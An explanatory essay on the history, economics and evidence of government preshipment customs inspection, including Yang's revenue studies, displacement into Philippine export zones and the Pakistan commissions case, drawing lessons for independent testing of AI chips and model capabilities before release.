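# What preshipment inspection teaches about independent verification of AI capabilities before release

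## How inspection before release works, in trade and in AI

In preshipment inspection, a hired private firm checks goods in the exporting country before they leave and reports the result to the importing country's government. More than fifty developing countries have tried it since 1985, according to *Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008), mostly because their governments did not trust their own customs officers to value imports honestly. The governments reasoned that a foreign firm with a reputation to lose would be less likely to take bribes than an official at the port.

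Governments now have a similar problem with artificial intelligence. They want to know how powerful a chip is before its manufacturer exports it, and what a new AI model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, before its developer releases it. But the company that knows most about the product also wants to sell it. One remedy is to have an outside laboratory test the product and certify the result. The United States already makes laboratory tests a condition of selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. There is little record in AI to show whether a government or the public can rely on such a laboratory's statement of what a chip or model can do, but there are forty years of experience with inspection in customs.

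### One shipment, step by step

According to McLinden's *Integrity in Customs*, written for the World Bank, customs services are hard to keep honest because even junior officers decide alone how much duty a trader owes, they do so face to face with the trader, and many earn very little. Suppose a German factory sells $100,000 worth of water pumps to an importer whose country charges 20 percent duty on pumps. The importer owes $20,000. If the importer declares the pumps at $60,000, which is called under-invoicing, the duty falls to $12,000. That saves $8,000, part of which can go to the officer who stamps the papers. The importer can also reduce the duty by declaring the pumps as a product with a lower rate.

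Under a preshipment inspection programme, the importer must first notify the inspection firm's local office. An inspection order then goes to the firm's agents abroad. According to an archived US government guide, *When Is Pre-Shipment Inspection Required?*, the order lists the declared value, the names of the importer and exporter, the country of supply and the customs code the importer has claimed. The agents then contact the factory to arrange a time and place for the inspection.

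The agents usually go to the exporter's premises or the port of departure, where they establish how many pumps there are, which tariff class they fall in and what they are worth. Finding the quantity is mostly a matter of counting, but the value has to be estimated, and the *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, governs how inspectors may do this. They must compare the contract price with the prices of identical or similar goods offered for export from the same country at about the same time, then allow for order size, delivery terms, seasonal swings, licence fees and many other factors. They may not use the factory's production costs or the price of pumps exported from another country. Exporters have never much liked the price comparison, and the US International Trade Commission (USITC) called it the most contentious aspect of the process, since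 an inspection firm could reject a price without any evidence that anyone had deliberately falsified it.

Within five working days of finishing the inspection and receiving the final documents, the inspection firm must either issue a Clean Report of Findings or explain in writing why it will not. Withholding the report came close to stopping a shipment, though inspection firms maintained that they had no power to do that. USITC pointed out that they could withhold the report, and that without it the exporter did not get paid and in some cases the goods did not clear customs. Many programmes also require a tamper-resistant seal on the container, so that the goods that arrive are the ones the agents inspected.

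When the container reaches port, Yang notes, the importing country's own customs officers still collect the duty in nearly all programmes, even though their honesty was in doubt to begin with. But the finance ministry now has an independent valuation. In *Pre-Shipment Inspection (PSI)*, Bureau Veritas' account of its own inspection service, the last step is to compare the duty collected with the firm's certificates, so that the government can investigate any shortfall. In the case of the pumps, somebody still has to compare the ministry's report valuing them at $100,000 with its receipt for $12,000 in duty.

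### Scale and cost

Private buyers used inspectors long before governments did. SGS (Société Générale de Surveillance), now based in Switzerland and for decades the largest firm in the business, began in 1878 as a grain inspection house in Rouen. Yang dates the government version to the programme that SGS proposed to Indonesia and started there in 1985. That is right for customs revenue, but an earlier kind existed, as Mikuriya (2009), in *The Evolution of Customs Valuation in the Developing World*, shows. Zaire found in 1963 that importers were using undervalued goods and "ghost shipments" to smuggle foreign currency out of the country, and it hired a firm to check quality and quantity. In 1965 it added price comparison, to catch importers who overstated prices for the same purpose. (Kunio Mikuriya became head of the World Customs Organization in the year of his thesis, and his sympathies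 lie with customs services rather than with the firms that governments hired to check on them. His facts are still the fullest available.)

Guinea and Bolivia followed Indonesia in 1986, and the Philippines did so in 1987. Programmes were running in 13 countries by 1990 and 34 by 1995, and 50 countries had used one at some time by the end of 2000. Four European firms held most of the contracts: SGS, Bureau Veritas, Cotecna and Inchcape Testing Services, which is now Intertek. They typically charged about 1 percent of the value inspected, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment, so the fee for the pumps would be $1,000. The client government usually paid, though in some countries the importer did.

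Yang estimates that total inspection fees were roughly $500 million a year during the 1990s, or 1.3 percent of the average client government's tax revenue. He had no payment records and assumed a 1 percent fee on 80 percent of recorded imports, so the figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. According to an IMF expert cited by Mikuriya, the customs services whose work the inspectors checked sometimes ran on budgets equal to 3 to 5 percent of the inspection bill, in countries such as Bolivia, Cameroon, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Uganda.

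Preshipment inspection covered only about 2 percent of world trade in the mid-1990s, according to *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement* (Rome, 2015). But the sub-Saharan African countries that used it accounted for nearly half of the region's trade, excluding South Africa's, and Nigeria made up much of that share.

### The rules, and what remains of the practice

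Exporters complained from the start about delays, red tape and what they saw as arbitrary price adjustments. The WTO Agreement, in force since 1995, is largely a response to those complaints. Because WTO treaties bind governments, the governments that hire inspection firms must ensure that the firms follow the rules. Inspectors must treat all exporters alike and keep what they learn confidential. They may not ask for manufacturing data on patented or secret processes, for internal pricing or for profit levels, and may request only as much unpublished technical data as they need to show compliance with a standard. Firms must have procedures to avoid conflicts of interest, including conflicts with other divisions of the same company. An exporter can take a grievance to the firm and, two working days later, to a review body called the Independent Entity. Its panels decide within eight working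 days, and their decisions bind both sides.

Mikuriya found only two cases that had ever reached the Independent Entity, in 2005 and 2006, both between the same exporter and the same inspection firm. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, which the US government writes for exporters, gives some reasons why there were so few, including fear of retaliation and a deposit of 17,500 Swiss francs.

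These rules protect the exporter from the inspector but do very little for an importing government whose inspector is careless or corrupt. Governments were responsible for checking their own inspectors, but a WTO working party found in the late 1990s that only two of the 35 governments then using inspection had audited the firms they were paying. Its 1999 report left such audits optional.

Two later changes reduced the use of preshipment inspection. From about 2000, developing countries began to apply the WTO's rules on customs valuation, under which an inspector's price can give customs a reason to question the declared value but cannot simply replace it. The second change was the Trade Facilitation Agreement, a WTO treaty on border procedures that 162 members have ratified, according to the WTO's *State of Play of the Trade Facilitation Agreement in 7 charts*. Its Article 10.5, reproduced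 in the WTO's *Measure 10.5*, bars members from requiring preshipment inspection for tariff classification and customs valuation, the work Indonesia hired SGS to do. Members may still require other kinds of preshipment inspection, such as for food safety or plant health. The article encourages them not to introduce new requirements of this kind, but the International Trade Centre's *Technical note on the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* confirms that this second part creates no legal obligation.

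The ban has applied to developed members since 22 February 2017, according to the WTO's *Implementation progress by measure*. Developing members set their own timetables, and some are long. Mali has until the end of 2028 and Togo until the end of 2030, according to the WTO's *Mali 10.5* and *Togo 10.5*. Thirty years after first hiring an inspection firm, Togo has asked for help in passing the firms' skills on to its own officers.

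The inspection industry's federation listed 41 client countries for preshipment inspection in 2001 and 31 in 2008, and only 14 of the 31 still had the traditional service. The best public evidence of current use comes from Switzerland, where inspection firms need a government permit for each foreign programme they serve. *Inspections avant expédition (PSI)*, a list kept by SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's secretariat, included ten countries in March 2026, among them Angola, where inspection is optional, and Indonesia, where it covers goods such as sheet glass and steel. The list covers only inspections on Swiss soil, and it probably overstates those because old permits stay on it. Chad is still listed with a permit from 2004, but according to the WTO's *Chad 10.5*, the country reported in November 2026 that it had ended preshipment inspection in 2010. WTO members are still arguing over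 preshipment inspection. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Customs Valuation Committee Discusses Preshipment Inspection Issues* reports that several members at a June 2026 meeting wanted to modernise the Independent Entity, which is hardly used.

A related practice, verification of conformity, has fared better than price inspection. SECO's *Vérifications de conformité (VOC) et établissements de certificats de conformité*, a companion list from the same month, lists 24 countries. The same firms check before export whether goods meet the importing country's safety, health or environmental standards, without having to estimate a price. The Central African Republic has refused entry to regulated products without such a certificate since April 2026, under a mandate that runs to 2031, according to SGS's *Central African Republic Enforces Mandatory CoC From April 2026* (2026). Kenya renewed its programme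 in February but now exempts goods from some parts of the world, according to SGS's *Kenya renews mandate for pre export verification of conformity services* (2026). This practice is closer than price inspection to what people propose for AI, where the certificate would show whether a chip or a model is within a permitted limit.

### Certificates, certifiers and capabilities

These checks are all forms of conformity assessment, the general term for any testing, inspection or certification that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Examples include a laboratory checking a kettle against an electrical standard and an inspector in Hamburg checking goods against Kenyan rules.

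Accreditation, one level above inspection, is formal confirmation by a recognised body that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditor examines the inspector and never sees most of the goods. In Britain the accreditor is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Its *Schedule of Accreditation* for SGS lists the firm under ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, as "Type A", the class for bodies independent of the parties whose goods they inspect. For SGS offices from Algiers to Vienna, the preshipment inspection entries in UKAS (2025) cover the determination of quantity and physical identification but do not mention value, which was always the hard part. Accreditation has also had its own failures, including the French breast-implant scandal.

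A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, not just what it usually does. A model that normally refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and a user who finds the right approach will get it. Testers therefore have to draw the ability out with prompts, tools, extra training and effort, which is called elicitation. A strong result shows that the model has the ability, but a weak one may mean either that the model lacks it or that the tester failed to elicit it, a difficulty that inspectors of water pumps do not have.

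### Four questions about any inspection

In most preshipment programmes, the client government chose and paid the inspector. In 1993, Bangladesh instead let importers choose among the firms. Mikuriya reports that the firms competed for importers by offering certification at a lower price, and that in 1997, amid allegations that the system was helping importers evade duty, the government in effect abandoned it. An AI developer that picks its own outside tester is in roughly the same position as the Bangladeshi importer. The comparison is inexact because a developer may want to learn something true about its own model, whereas the importer already knew what the goods had cost.

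A certificate is also no more reliable than the measurement behind it. Measuring a chip's computing speed is more like counting pumps, because two competent laboratories testing the same chip with the same method should get much the same number. A model's capabilities are harder to check than even the price of the pumps, which inspectors can at least compare with market prices.

Inspection also depends on someone acting on the report. Yang writes that success was "far from guaranteed" because governments sometimes hired inspectors under pressure from international lenders and might never use the data. The senior officials who received the reports might also lack the expertise to use them or be corrupt themselves. Similarly, findings about an AI model might never reach anyone with both the power and the desire to delay its release.

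Last, the inspected party can shift the unwanted conduct to goods, routes or activities that nobody inspects, which is called displacement. Preshipment inspection programmes commonly exempted shipments below a threshold of between $500 and $5,000, which gave importers a reason to split large orders into small ones. To prevent this, the WTO Agreement denied the exemption to part shipments. But there were other ways to avoid inspection, and in Togo, which had porous borders and a large informal trade, many consignments arrived without a certificate. In AI, a buyer can resell a chip to a third country after it has passed inspection. A developer can alter a model after the test, or use it inside the company without ever formally releasing it.

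### When honesty pays

An inspector who can be bribed is no improvement on a customs officer who can be bribed. What would keep the inspector honest? Let B be the gain from giving a false pass, meaning a certificate of compliance for something that does not comply. Let q be the chance that somebody catches the false pass, and L the inspector's loss in that event. Honest reporting pays when

q × L > B

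The idea is old in the economics of crime and corruption. Yang traces the theoretical work on remedies to Becker and Stigler in 1974. He mentions two standard remedies, closer monitoring and higher wages, and both fit the formula. Monitoring raises q, and higher wages raise L because a better-paid official has more to lose.

In the pump example, the importer saves $8,000 if the inspector certifies the pumps at $60,000, and might offer half of that, so B is $4,000. All the figures here are invented.

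| Who is deciding | q | L | q × L | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that can lose only its fee | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | No |
| A firm that can lose a contract worth $5 million | 1% | $5,000,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| An employee who can lose a job worth $60,000 | 1% | $60,000 | $600 | No |
| The same employee, with one shipment in ten checked again | 10% | $60,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

The contract row supports hiring a large firm with a reputation to protect. The employee rows weaken that case, because the inspector in the factory does not own the firm's reputation. Either the firm polices its own staff or the client pays for back-checks, which are second, independent measurements of a sample of what the inspector has already reported on.

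The same condition holds if the inspector cheats repeatedly. An inspector who sells false passes until caught sells 1/q of them on average and collects B/q. Honesty is more profitable when L is larger than B/q, which is the same inequality rearranged. At a 1 percent chance of detection, the inspector sells an average of a hundred false passes and collects $400,000, which is still a bad bargain for the firm with the $5 million contract but a very good one for its employee.

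Real programmes were weak on all three terms. Only two of 35 governments audited their inspectors, so q cannot have been high. L depends on a credible threat to take the contract elsewhere, and the WTO working party thought there was too little competition among the few firms with the necessary network of offices. Where the inspected party chooses the inspector, as in Bangladesh, B includes not just any bribe but all the future business that a strict inspector would lose. The fee can create the opposite incentive, because a firm that earns a percentage of the value it certifies gains a little by certifying too high. The inspection firms' federation agreed to consider charging on the declared value instead.

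For AI, the difficult term is q, the chance that a false report is caught. If a laboratory misreports a chip's speed, another laboratory can repeat the measurement a week later. A false pass for a model may come to light only when a user elicits a capability that the tester did not, and by then it is hard to tell whether the tester was dishonest or just poor at elicitation. A client that cannot tell the two apart will struggle to make L, the tester's loss if caught, large for dishonest testers without also scaring off honest ones.

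## Customs revenue under preshipment inspection: fifty countries and the Philippines

Governments hired inspection firms mainly to collect more import duty, so finance ministries' records should show whether collections rose after the inspectors arrived. Yang, an economist at the University of Michigan, published two papers on this in February 2008 that seem at first to disagree. In *Integrity for Hire*, which covers 104 developing countries, import duties rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years of a typical programme. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) is about the Philippines, where the government extended inspection to small shipments in 1990. Importers moved their goods to a channel that nobody inspected, and the government lost about $37 million.

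### Duties before and after the inspectors came

The countries that hired inspectors were poorer in the early 1980s than other developing countries and had more corrupt bureaucracies. Comparing their revenue with everyone else's would mostly show that poor and corrupt governments collect less tax, so Yang compared each country with its own past. His data run from 1980 to 2000, but only 19 of the 104 countries, including Indonesia, Bolivia and Kenya, have figures from both before and after inspection began. His estimate depends on those 19. The other 85 mainly help to show how import duties were changing everywhere in a given year.

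In simplified form, his equation is

log of import duties = a × (inspection in force) + country effect + year effect + country trend + controls + error

The country effect removes everything permanent about a country, and the year effect removes whatever affected all countries at once. The trend accounts for duties that were already rising or falling. The coefficient *a* then measures any jump in duties away from the country's own trend when inspection began.

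For the first five years of a programme, the coefficient a was about 0.20, a rise of 22 percent in duties. In Yang's other versions of the equation it was between 0.14 and 0.28, which is where the range of 15 to 30 percent comes from. His year-by-year plot of duties is flat for the nine years before a programme and climbs as soon as one starts. If governments had called in inspectors after an unusually bad year, duties would have recovered anyway, but the plot shows no dip before programmes began.

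Six of the 19 countries had ended their programmes by the end of 2000. Afterwards, the duties they collected were, on average, no higher than would be expected if they had never hired an inspector. That would mean the gains ended when the programmes did, but six cases are too few to rule out a lasting gain of a third.

### Other reforms at the same time

A finance minister who hires SGS probably does other things too. Yang found that a country was about four times as likely to start inspection if it had appointed a new finance minister the year before, so we could easily credit the inspectors with the results of the minister's other work.

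His simplest check was to look at other taxes. A more honest government or an economic boom should increase revenue from income and sales taxes as well as import duties, but other tax revenue barely changed when inspection began. He also checked whether governments had raised their tariffs, and found no sign of it. When he controlled for tariffs and other taxes as flexibly as he could, the estimate fell to 0.14, the bottom of his range.

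In his most original check, Yang tested whether new leaders, rather than inspection, caused the effect. For each of the 19 countries, he identified the national leader, finance minister and head of customs in every year, and started a new period whenever any of the three changed. Indonesia had the same president for 19 of the 21 years but still has nine periods. He then compared duties only within periods, so the start of inspection counted only if the same three people were in charge before and after it. If new leaders had been the cause, the estimated effect should have shrunk. Instead, the estimate for the first five years of inspection was higher in this check, at 0.28 rather than 0.20, although the margins of error are too wide to say that the two figures differ.

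The leadership test does not rule out a second reform by the same people. If a customs chief brought in inspectors in January and computerised the main port in June, the test would attribute the effects of both to the inspectors. The check on other taxes would not help, since a better-run port would raise revenue from import duties but not from income tax. Yang also notes that leaders who raise revenue may keep their jobs longer, in which case the comparison would overrepresent successful governments and overstate the benefit of inspection.

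Still, the increase came in the one tax that the inspectors dealt with, and it came when they started work, which is hard to explain without giving them some of the credit. From the sixth year onward the estimate roughly doubles, to between 0.43 and 0.46. Governments may have been learning how to use the information, but Yang treats this explanation as speculative. Much of the extra rise comes around the eighth year, when other taxes begin to rise as well.

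### Did it pay?

Before inspection, the 19 governments collected an average of $15.25 in duty on every $100 of imports. At Yang's lowest estimate of the effect, 0.14, inspection raises that to $17.54, a gain of $2.29. He assumed that firms inspected 90 percent of imports and charged 1 percent of the value inspected, or 90 cents per $100 of imports. The gain is about 2.6 times the cost (2.55 before rounding).

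The lowest estimate was the cautious choice, but it is also uncertain. On Yang's figures, its 95 percent interval runs from a rise in duties of about 1 percent to one of about 32 percent, so each dollar of fees could have returned anything from 20 cents to more than five dollars. A typical programme probably paid for itself, since it needed to raise duties by only about 6 percent, but the data do not rule out a loss.

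The calculation compares only duties with fees. It leaves out the cost of delays to traders and, as Yang notes, the bribe income that customs officers lost.

### Two sets of books

Higher duties do not prove that there was less fraud. To get closer to fraud itself, economists use the fact that most shipments enter the official records twice, once when they leave the exporting country and again when they arrive. The method goes back at least to the 1950s. If German customs records $100,000 worth of pumps leaving for a country that records only $60,000 worth arriving, somebody has probably under-invoiced them. The usual measure is

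trade gap = log(recorded exports) − log(recorded imports)

which for the pumps is about 0.51. With honest records it would be slightly below zero, because import values usually include freight and insurance and export values do not.

The same records give a rough measure of misclassification. If importers declare pumps as another product with a lower duty, recorded imports of pumps fall short of recorded exports of pumps, while recorded imports of the other product exceed its recorded exports. The more misclassification there is, the more the gap between recorded exports and imports should vary from product to product.

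Yang had such records for 39 countries, but only nine had records from both before and after inspection began. In the first five years of a programme, recorded imports rose by about 7 percent relative to what the exporting countries recorded, and the gaps between the two figures became more similar across products. Both changes would be expected if fraud had fallen. After five years the 7 percent increase had disappeared, which is another reason to be wary of the large gains in duty in later years.

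Even in the early years, less under-invoicing can explain only part of the extra revenue. Duties in these countries rose by about 26 percent, but a 7 percent increase in declared values, spread evenly over all goods, would raise duties by 7 percent. The rest would have to come from correct classification, the fact that under-invoicing had been worst on high-tariff goods, less theft of duties by officers, or reforms unrelated to inspection.

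Trade gaps are noisy because exchange rates move between a shipment's departure and arrival, and two officials can honestly classify the same product differently. Goods may also pass through a third country, so that one country records the wrong origin or destination. Most of this noise matters little when economists study changes over time, unless the errors also change when inspection starts. It would be a bigger problem if traders falsified export papers to match the import papers. Yang thinks they had little reason to, since customs services in different countries rarely compared records.

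### Argentina, Indonesia and the Philippines

An average over 19 countries can hide programmes that made things worse. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) estimated the effect country by country and found that under-invoicing fell in the Philippines after inspection began but rose in Argentina and Indonesia.

They also built a model in which importers may understate the value of their goods, customs officers may collude with them, and a private firm supplies information about the shipment. In the model, hiring the firm can either reduce fraud or increase it. Fraud might fall because, once a report values the pumps at $100,000, an officer who accepts a declaration of $60,000 leaves evidence against himself.

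A rise is more surprising, but it could happen in several ways. Customs may stop checking prices because it now pays an inspector to do so, and the inspector's mistakes then go through where an alert officer would have caught them. If the inspector wrongly certifies the pumps at $60,000, the importer can show a respectable foreign firm's certificate to any officer who doubts the price. A corrupt officer who had not noticed the under-invoicing can also learn from a correct report that $8,000 is at stake and which importer to approach for a bribe. If nobody above him reads the report, he can take the bribe and keep quiet.

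The result for Indonesia is shaky because an earlier version of the study, *Tariff evasion and customs corruption* (Cadot, Ansón and Olarreaga, 2003), reported no significant effect there. The findings for Argentina and the Philippines are the same in both versions, so they deserve more weight. Indonesia's programme may also have had benefits that do not appear in fraud data, since surveys Yang cites found that goods cleared customs dramatically faster.

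These findings need not contradict Yang's. All three countries are among his 19, and the average effect can be positive even if inspection failed in some of them. He also measured mainly revenue, while Anson and colleagues measured under-invoicing, and one can improve without the other.

Neither study measured how accurate the inspectors were. When the importing country recorded the pumps at $60,000, the inspector may have valued them at that amount, out of carelessness or for a bribe, or he may have valued them correctly and been ignored by customs. The trade gap is 0.51 either way. A smaller gap is just as ambiguous, because importers may become more honest when they merely expect a competent inspection. Only back-checks could have measured accuracy, and almost no client government audited its inspectors, so economists had little data. The studies evaluate the whole process, from the inspector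 at the factory to the ministry that receives his report, without showing which steps worked or failed.

### Small shipments in the Philippines

In 1989 the Philippines required inspection for imports from only nine places: Brunei, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split their orders or understated the value of shipments slightly over the limit.

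The government lowered the limit to $2,500 on 2 May 1990 and to $500 on 1 November, both times without warning. Customs data show that after the May change, shipments between $2,500 and $5,000 became scarcer and shipments just under $2,500 multiplied. In November, those shipments became scarcer too. Imports from the rest of the world, which were not inspected at any value, showed no such pattern.

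Those other imports were Yang's comparison group. Anything that affected all Philippine imports, such as a change in customs officers' pay or in the penalties for smuggling, should have affected both groups alike. He found no sign that the two groups were already diverging in the 18 months before the reform.

Importers could still avoid inspection by using export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers can bring in materials without paying duty, because the Philippines exempted goods bound for these zones. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. The table shows the share of imports, by value, that entered by each route.

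| Type of shipment | Nine inspected origins, before | After | All other origins, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Under $500 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Bound for an export processing zone | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

The share going to the zones rose by 4.2 percentage points for the nine inspected origins and 0.5 points for the others, a difference of 3.7 points. Yang's regression, which gives more weight to the countries and products that mattered most before the reform, estimates the shift at 2.7 points. The share of newly inspected small shipments fell by 1.7 points. Importers hardly used the one remaining loophole for small shipments, the exemption for those below $500.

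Across all three channels, the net increase was 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3, so Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance had not changed. On his figures, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5, so the result does not show that enforcement achieved nothing. He also measured only channels visible in the data, which leaves out any importers who switched to outright smuggling.

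Importers evidently moved goods into the zones to avoid duty, not only to escape the delay of an inspection, because goods with high tariffs and large import volumes moved more. For a product group such as paper, Yang's estimates imply that a tariff 10 percentage points higher would have moved a further 1.6 percent of imports out of small shipments and into the zones. Yang writes of duty avoidance and not just smuggling because some of this was legal. For example, a manufacturer who had been splitting shipments could move his factory into a zone and lawfully stop paying duty on materials.

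These results also suggest another explanation for the fall in Philippine under-invoicing that Anson and colleagues found. An importer who pays no duty has no reason to understate the value of his goods. When goods move into a duty-free zone, recorded imports may therefore become more accurate while the government collects less revenue, and researchers measuring trade gaps would count this as a success.

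### When an importer switches

Yang explains displacement with a short model. An importer owes D in duty and evades a share s of it. Evasion has a running cost, c × s², which rises steeply because hiding most of a shipment attracts far more attention than hiding a little. There may also be a fixed cost, F, such as setting up a front company in a processing zone. The importer's profit from evasion is

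D × s − c × s² − F

The most profitable share to evade is D/2c, which gives a profit of D²/4c − F. An importer switches to a new method when the extra profit it brings, before the fixed cost, exceeds that cost.

In an example with invented figures, splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a c of $64,000 under the old limit. Lowering the limit means more and smaller packages, which raises c to $160,000. Using a zone has a fixed cost of $10,000 but a c of only $50,000, because officers barely look at goods that owe no duty.

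| | Large importer | Small importer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty owed | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit from splitting, old limit | $25,000 | $6,250 |
| Profit from splitting, new limit | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Profit from the zone, before set-up cost | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit from the zone, after set-up cost | $22,000 | −$2,000 |
| Duty evaded, old limit | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Duty evaded, new limit | $64,000 | $5,000 |

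Under the old limit, both importers split their shipments. Under the new one, the large importer would gain $22,000 more from using the zone than from splitting. That exceeds the $10,000 set-up cost, so he switches. The small importer would gain only $5,500 more, so he keeps splitting. With these costs, switching is worthwhile for an importer whose duty bill is above about $54,000.

The small importer now evades less duty, as the government intended. The large importer evades more than he did before the reform, because the new method costs little to run once he has paid to set it up. If there are two small importers for every large one, the three together evade $74,000 in duty, down from $75,000. An official who looked only at split shipments would see evasion by that method fall from $75,000 to $10,000 and might well conclude that the reform had worked.

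Displacement is therefore worst where the most money is at stake. This is a problem for inspecting AI chips, because setting up a shell company in a third country costs little compared with a large chip order. A rule that covers only some chips, destinations or sellers would stop small buyers more reliably than large ones.

### The bill, and Yang's own reconciliation

The Philippine extension was also expensive. The inspection firm charged at least $225 per shipment, and between December 1990 and February 1992 there were 124,639 shipments in the newly inspected range. These shipments averaged roughly $2,000 in value, so the fee was about 11 percent of their value, compared with an average tariff of about 18 percent.

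Yang credits the reform with $21.9 million in extra duty, which is generous because it assumes importers had previously paid no duty on the goods involved. The government saved another $2.7 million on inspections that were no longer needed once goods had moved elsewhere. But it paid $28.0 million for the new inspections and lost $33.3 million in duty on goods that went to the zones, for a net loss of $36.8 million in 15 months. Even before counting the duty lost to displacement, the new inspections cost more than the extra duty they brought in, so the old exemption for small shipments was defensible.

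In a footnote to *Integrity for Hire*, Yang uses differences in coverage to reconcile this with the finding that inspection raised revenue across 19 countries, including the Philippines. Until March 1992, the Philippine programme applied to less than half of the country's imports, and importers had plenty of ways to avoid inspection. Most other programmes covered much more, typically 80 to 90 percent of imports where figures exist. In March 1992, the Philippines extended inspection to essentially all imports, which left importers far fewer ways to avoid it.

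The explanation is plausible, but it does not quite fit the displacement he measured, because the goods had moved into processing zones. Extending inspection to more countries of origin would not have closed that route unless inspection also covered the zones. The two papers also measure different things. *Integrity for Hire* estimates what happened when a government introduced inspection, usually for most of its imports, while the Philippine paper concerns the last few percent of an existing programme. Inspecting large shipments may pay very well even if inspecting small ones does not.

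### Later evidence

Chalendard (2015), in *Use of Internal Information, External Information Acquisition and Customs Underreporting*, compared products from different trading partners using 2013 customs records from one African country, whose name he had to keep confidential. Each additional percentage point of shipments that inspectors checked was associated with a trade gap about 0.36 percent smaller.

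That figure may be too low, because inspection firms look hardest at the shipments they distrust, so inspection and fraud tend to occur together. Chalendard therefore used the share of a product's shipments that passed through the country's main customs office, which should predict inspection without itself affecting fraud. The type of goods and the use of containers influenced both which office handled a shipment and whether a firm inspected it. He argues that the main office was no stricter than the others. Using this variable roughly doubled the estimate, to 0.7 percent. The argument fails if goods in containers are easier or harder to undervalue for some other reason.

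Chalendard found a similar pattern in recorded weights, which is useful because weight does not depend on anyone's opinion of the price. He is a little more cautious in the version published as International Centre for Tax and Development Working Paper 62, where he writes that inspection "seems to increase tax enforcement". He did not test whether inspection was worth the fee.

Chalendard's other main finding is that gaps were also smaller for products that the country had imported often. Each 1 percent increase in previous declarations went with a gap about 0.4 percent smaller, which he attributes to officers remembering what similar goods cost. As far as he knew, no customs service in sub-Saharan Africa was systematically comparing new declarations with its own old ones, so some governments may have been buying price information that they already had.

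Other studies also find that results depend on the country. According to Chalendard's summary, *Determinants and Pervasiveness of the Evasion* (Jean and Mitaritonna, 2010) found that inspection seemed to work less well in the least developed countries, which are most likely to need it. In Madagascar, where researchers ran experiments inside the customs service, Chalendard and Duhaut found that outside advice on values raised much less revenue when the opportunities for graft were large.

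The evidence on trade volumes is weaker. Inspection might increase trade by sparing honest importers from extortion at the port, or reduce it by adding cost and delay. Yang found that imports did not change in the first five years and were about 13 percent higher after that, but he regards the later figure as speculative, like the later gains in duty. *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections* (Beverelli, Braml and colleagues, 2022) also describes effects on trade that vary.

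### Somebody has to use the reports

As Yang warned, none of these programmes could work unless the importing government used the reports, and customs officers could ignore the report on any given shipment. Johnson (2001) concluded in the World Bank paper *Committing to Civil Service Reform* that a country that hires an inspection firm but reforms nothing else will find preshipment inspection "more of a fiscal burden than a panacea".

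A government does not need to check every inspection report. In the African country Chalendard studied, importers apparently declared whatever value the inspection firm had reported, which avoided disputes. But they had a reason to do so only while they believed that customs might compare the two figures. That belief is hard to sustain if officers accept mismatched papers year after year, or if the officials who should be checking have something to hide. In Pakistan, prosecutors accused leading politicians of taking commissions from the inspection firms.

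None of these economists had data on how often a ministry compared the inspection reports with its customs receipts, or what it did when they differed. A ministry pays the same fees whether or not it uses the reports. Differences in use may explain much of why the same service, from the same few firms, seems to have reduced fraud in one country and increased it in another.

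## Pakistan and the Oil-for-Food Programme: how inspection firms won their contracts

Pakistani prosecutors accused SGS and its subsidiary Cotecna of paying the prime minister's family for the contract to inspect the country's imports, so any corruption took place before inspections began. The best records of how inspection firms won public contracts in the 1990s come from a Geneva magistrate's investigation of the Pakistani deal and a United Nations inquiry into the Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, both of which covered Cotecna.

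### The commissions

In July 2003 the magistrate, Daniel Devaud, found former prime minister Benazir Bhutto guilty of money laundering. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2003) printed his order, which remains the most detailed account of the deal. Another Geneva court later quashed the conviction, so what follows is only one magistrate's reading of the documents. Bhutto always denied the charges and, according to Swissinfo, blamed them on her rival Nawaz Sharif.

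Devaud found that Cotecna had already held a Pakistani customs contract in 1990 and 1991, and paid 6 percent of its fees to a company belonging to Bhutto's mother. Pakistan held an international tender in 1992. Its revenue board signed a letter of intent with SGS, but no contract followed. After Bhutto returned to power in autumn 1993, SGS managers turned their attention from the revenue board to her husband, Asif Ali Zardari. One advised in a February 1994 memo that SGS could forget the civil servants for a time, because "they will not be the one making the decision".

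In March 1994 Hans Fischer, who ran SGS's government contracts division, signed commission agreements with the family's Geneva lawyer, Jens Schlegelmilch. Robert Massey, Cotecna's chief executive, signed similar letters in June. SGS already owned at least 90 percent of Cotecna, so the two firms were hardly competitors. Both promised a percentage of whatever Pakistan paid them if they won the contract. The table gives the rates and totals from the second part of the order, also published in Dawn.

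| Recipient | Owner, according to Devaud | Share of SGS's fees | Share of Cotecna's fees | Paid, 1995–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomer Finance | Zardari and Bhutto | 6% | 6% | $8.19 million |
| Nassam Overseas | Bhutto's brother-in-law | 3% | 3% | $3.81 million |
| Jens Schlegelmilch | – | 1% | 1.25% | $1.54 million |
| Total | | 10% | 10.25% | $13.54 million |

Bhutto, who was also finance minister, awarded the contract on 29 September 1994 over the opposition of her customs service. The firms divided the work by country of origin. Pakistani investigators later estimated that the firms had earned more than $131 million by inspecting $15.4 billion of imports. A tenth of those earnings, about $13 million, is close to Devaud's total, so the payments are consistent with what had been promised.

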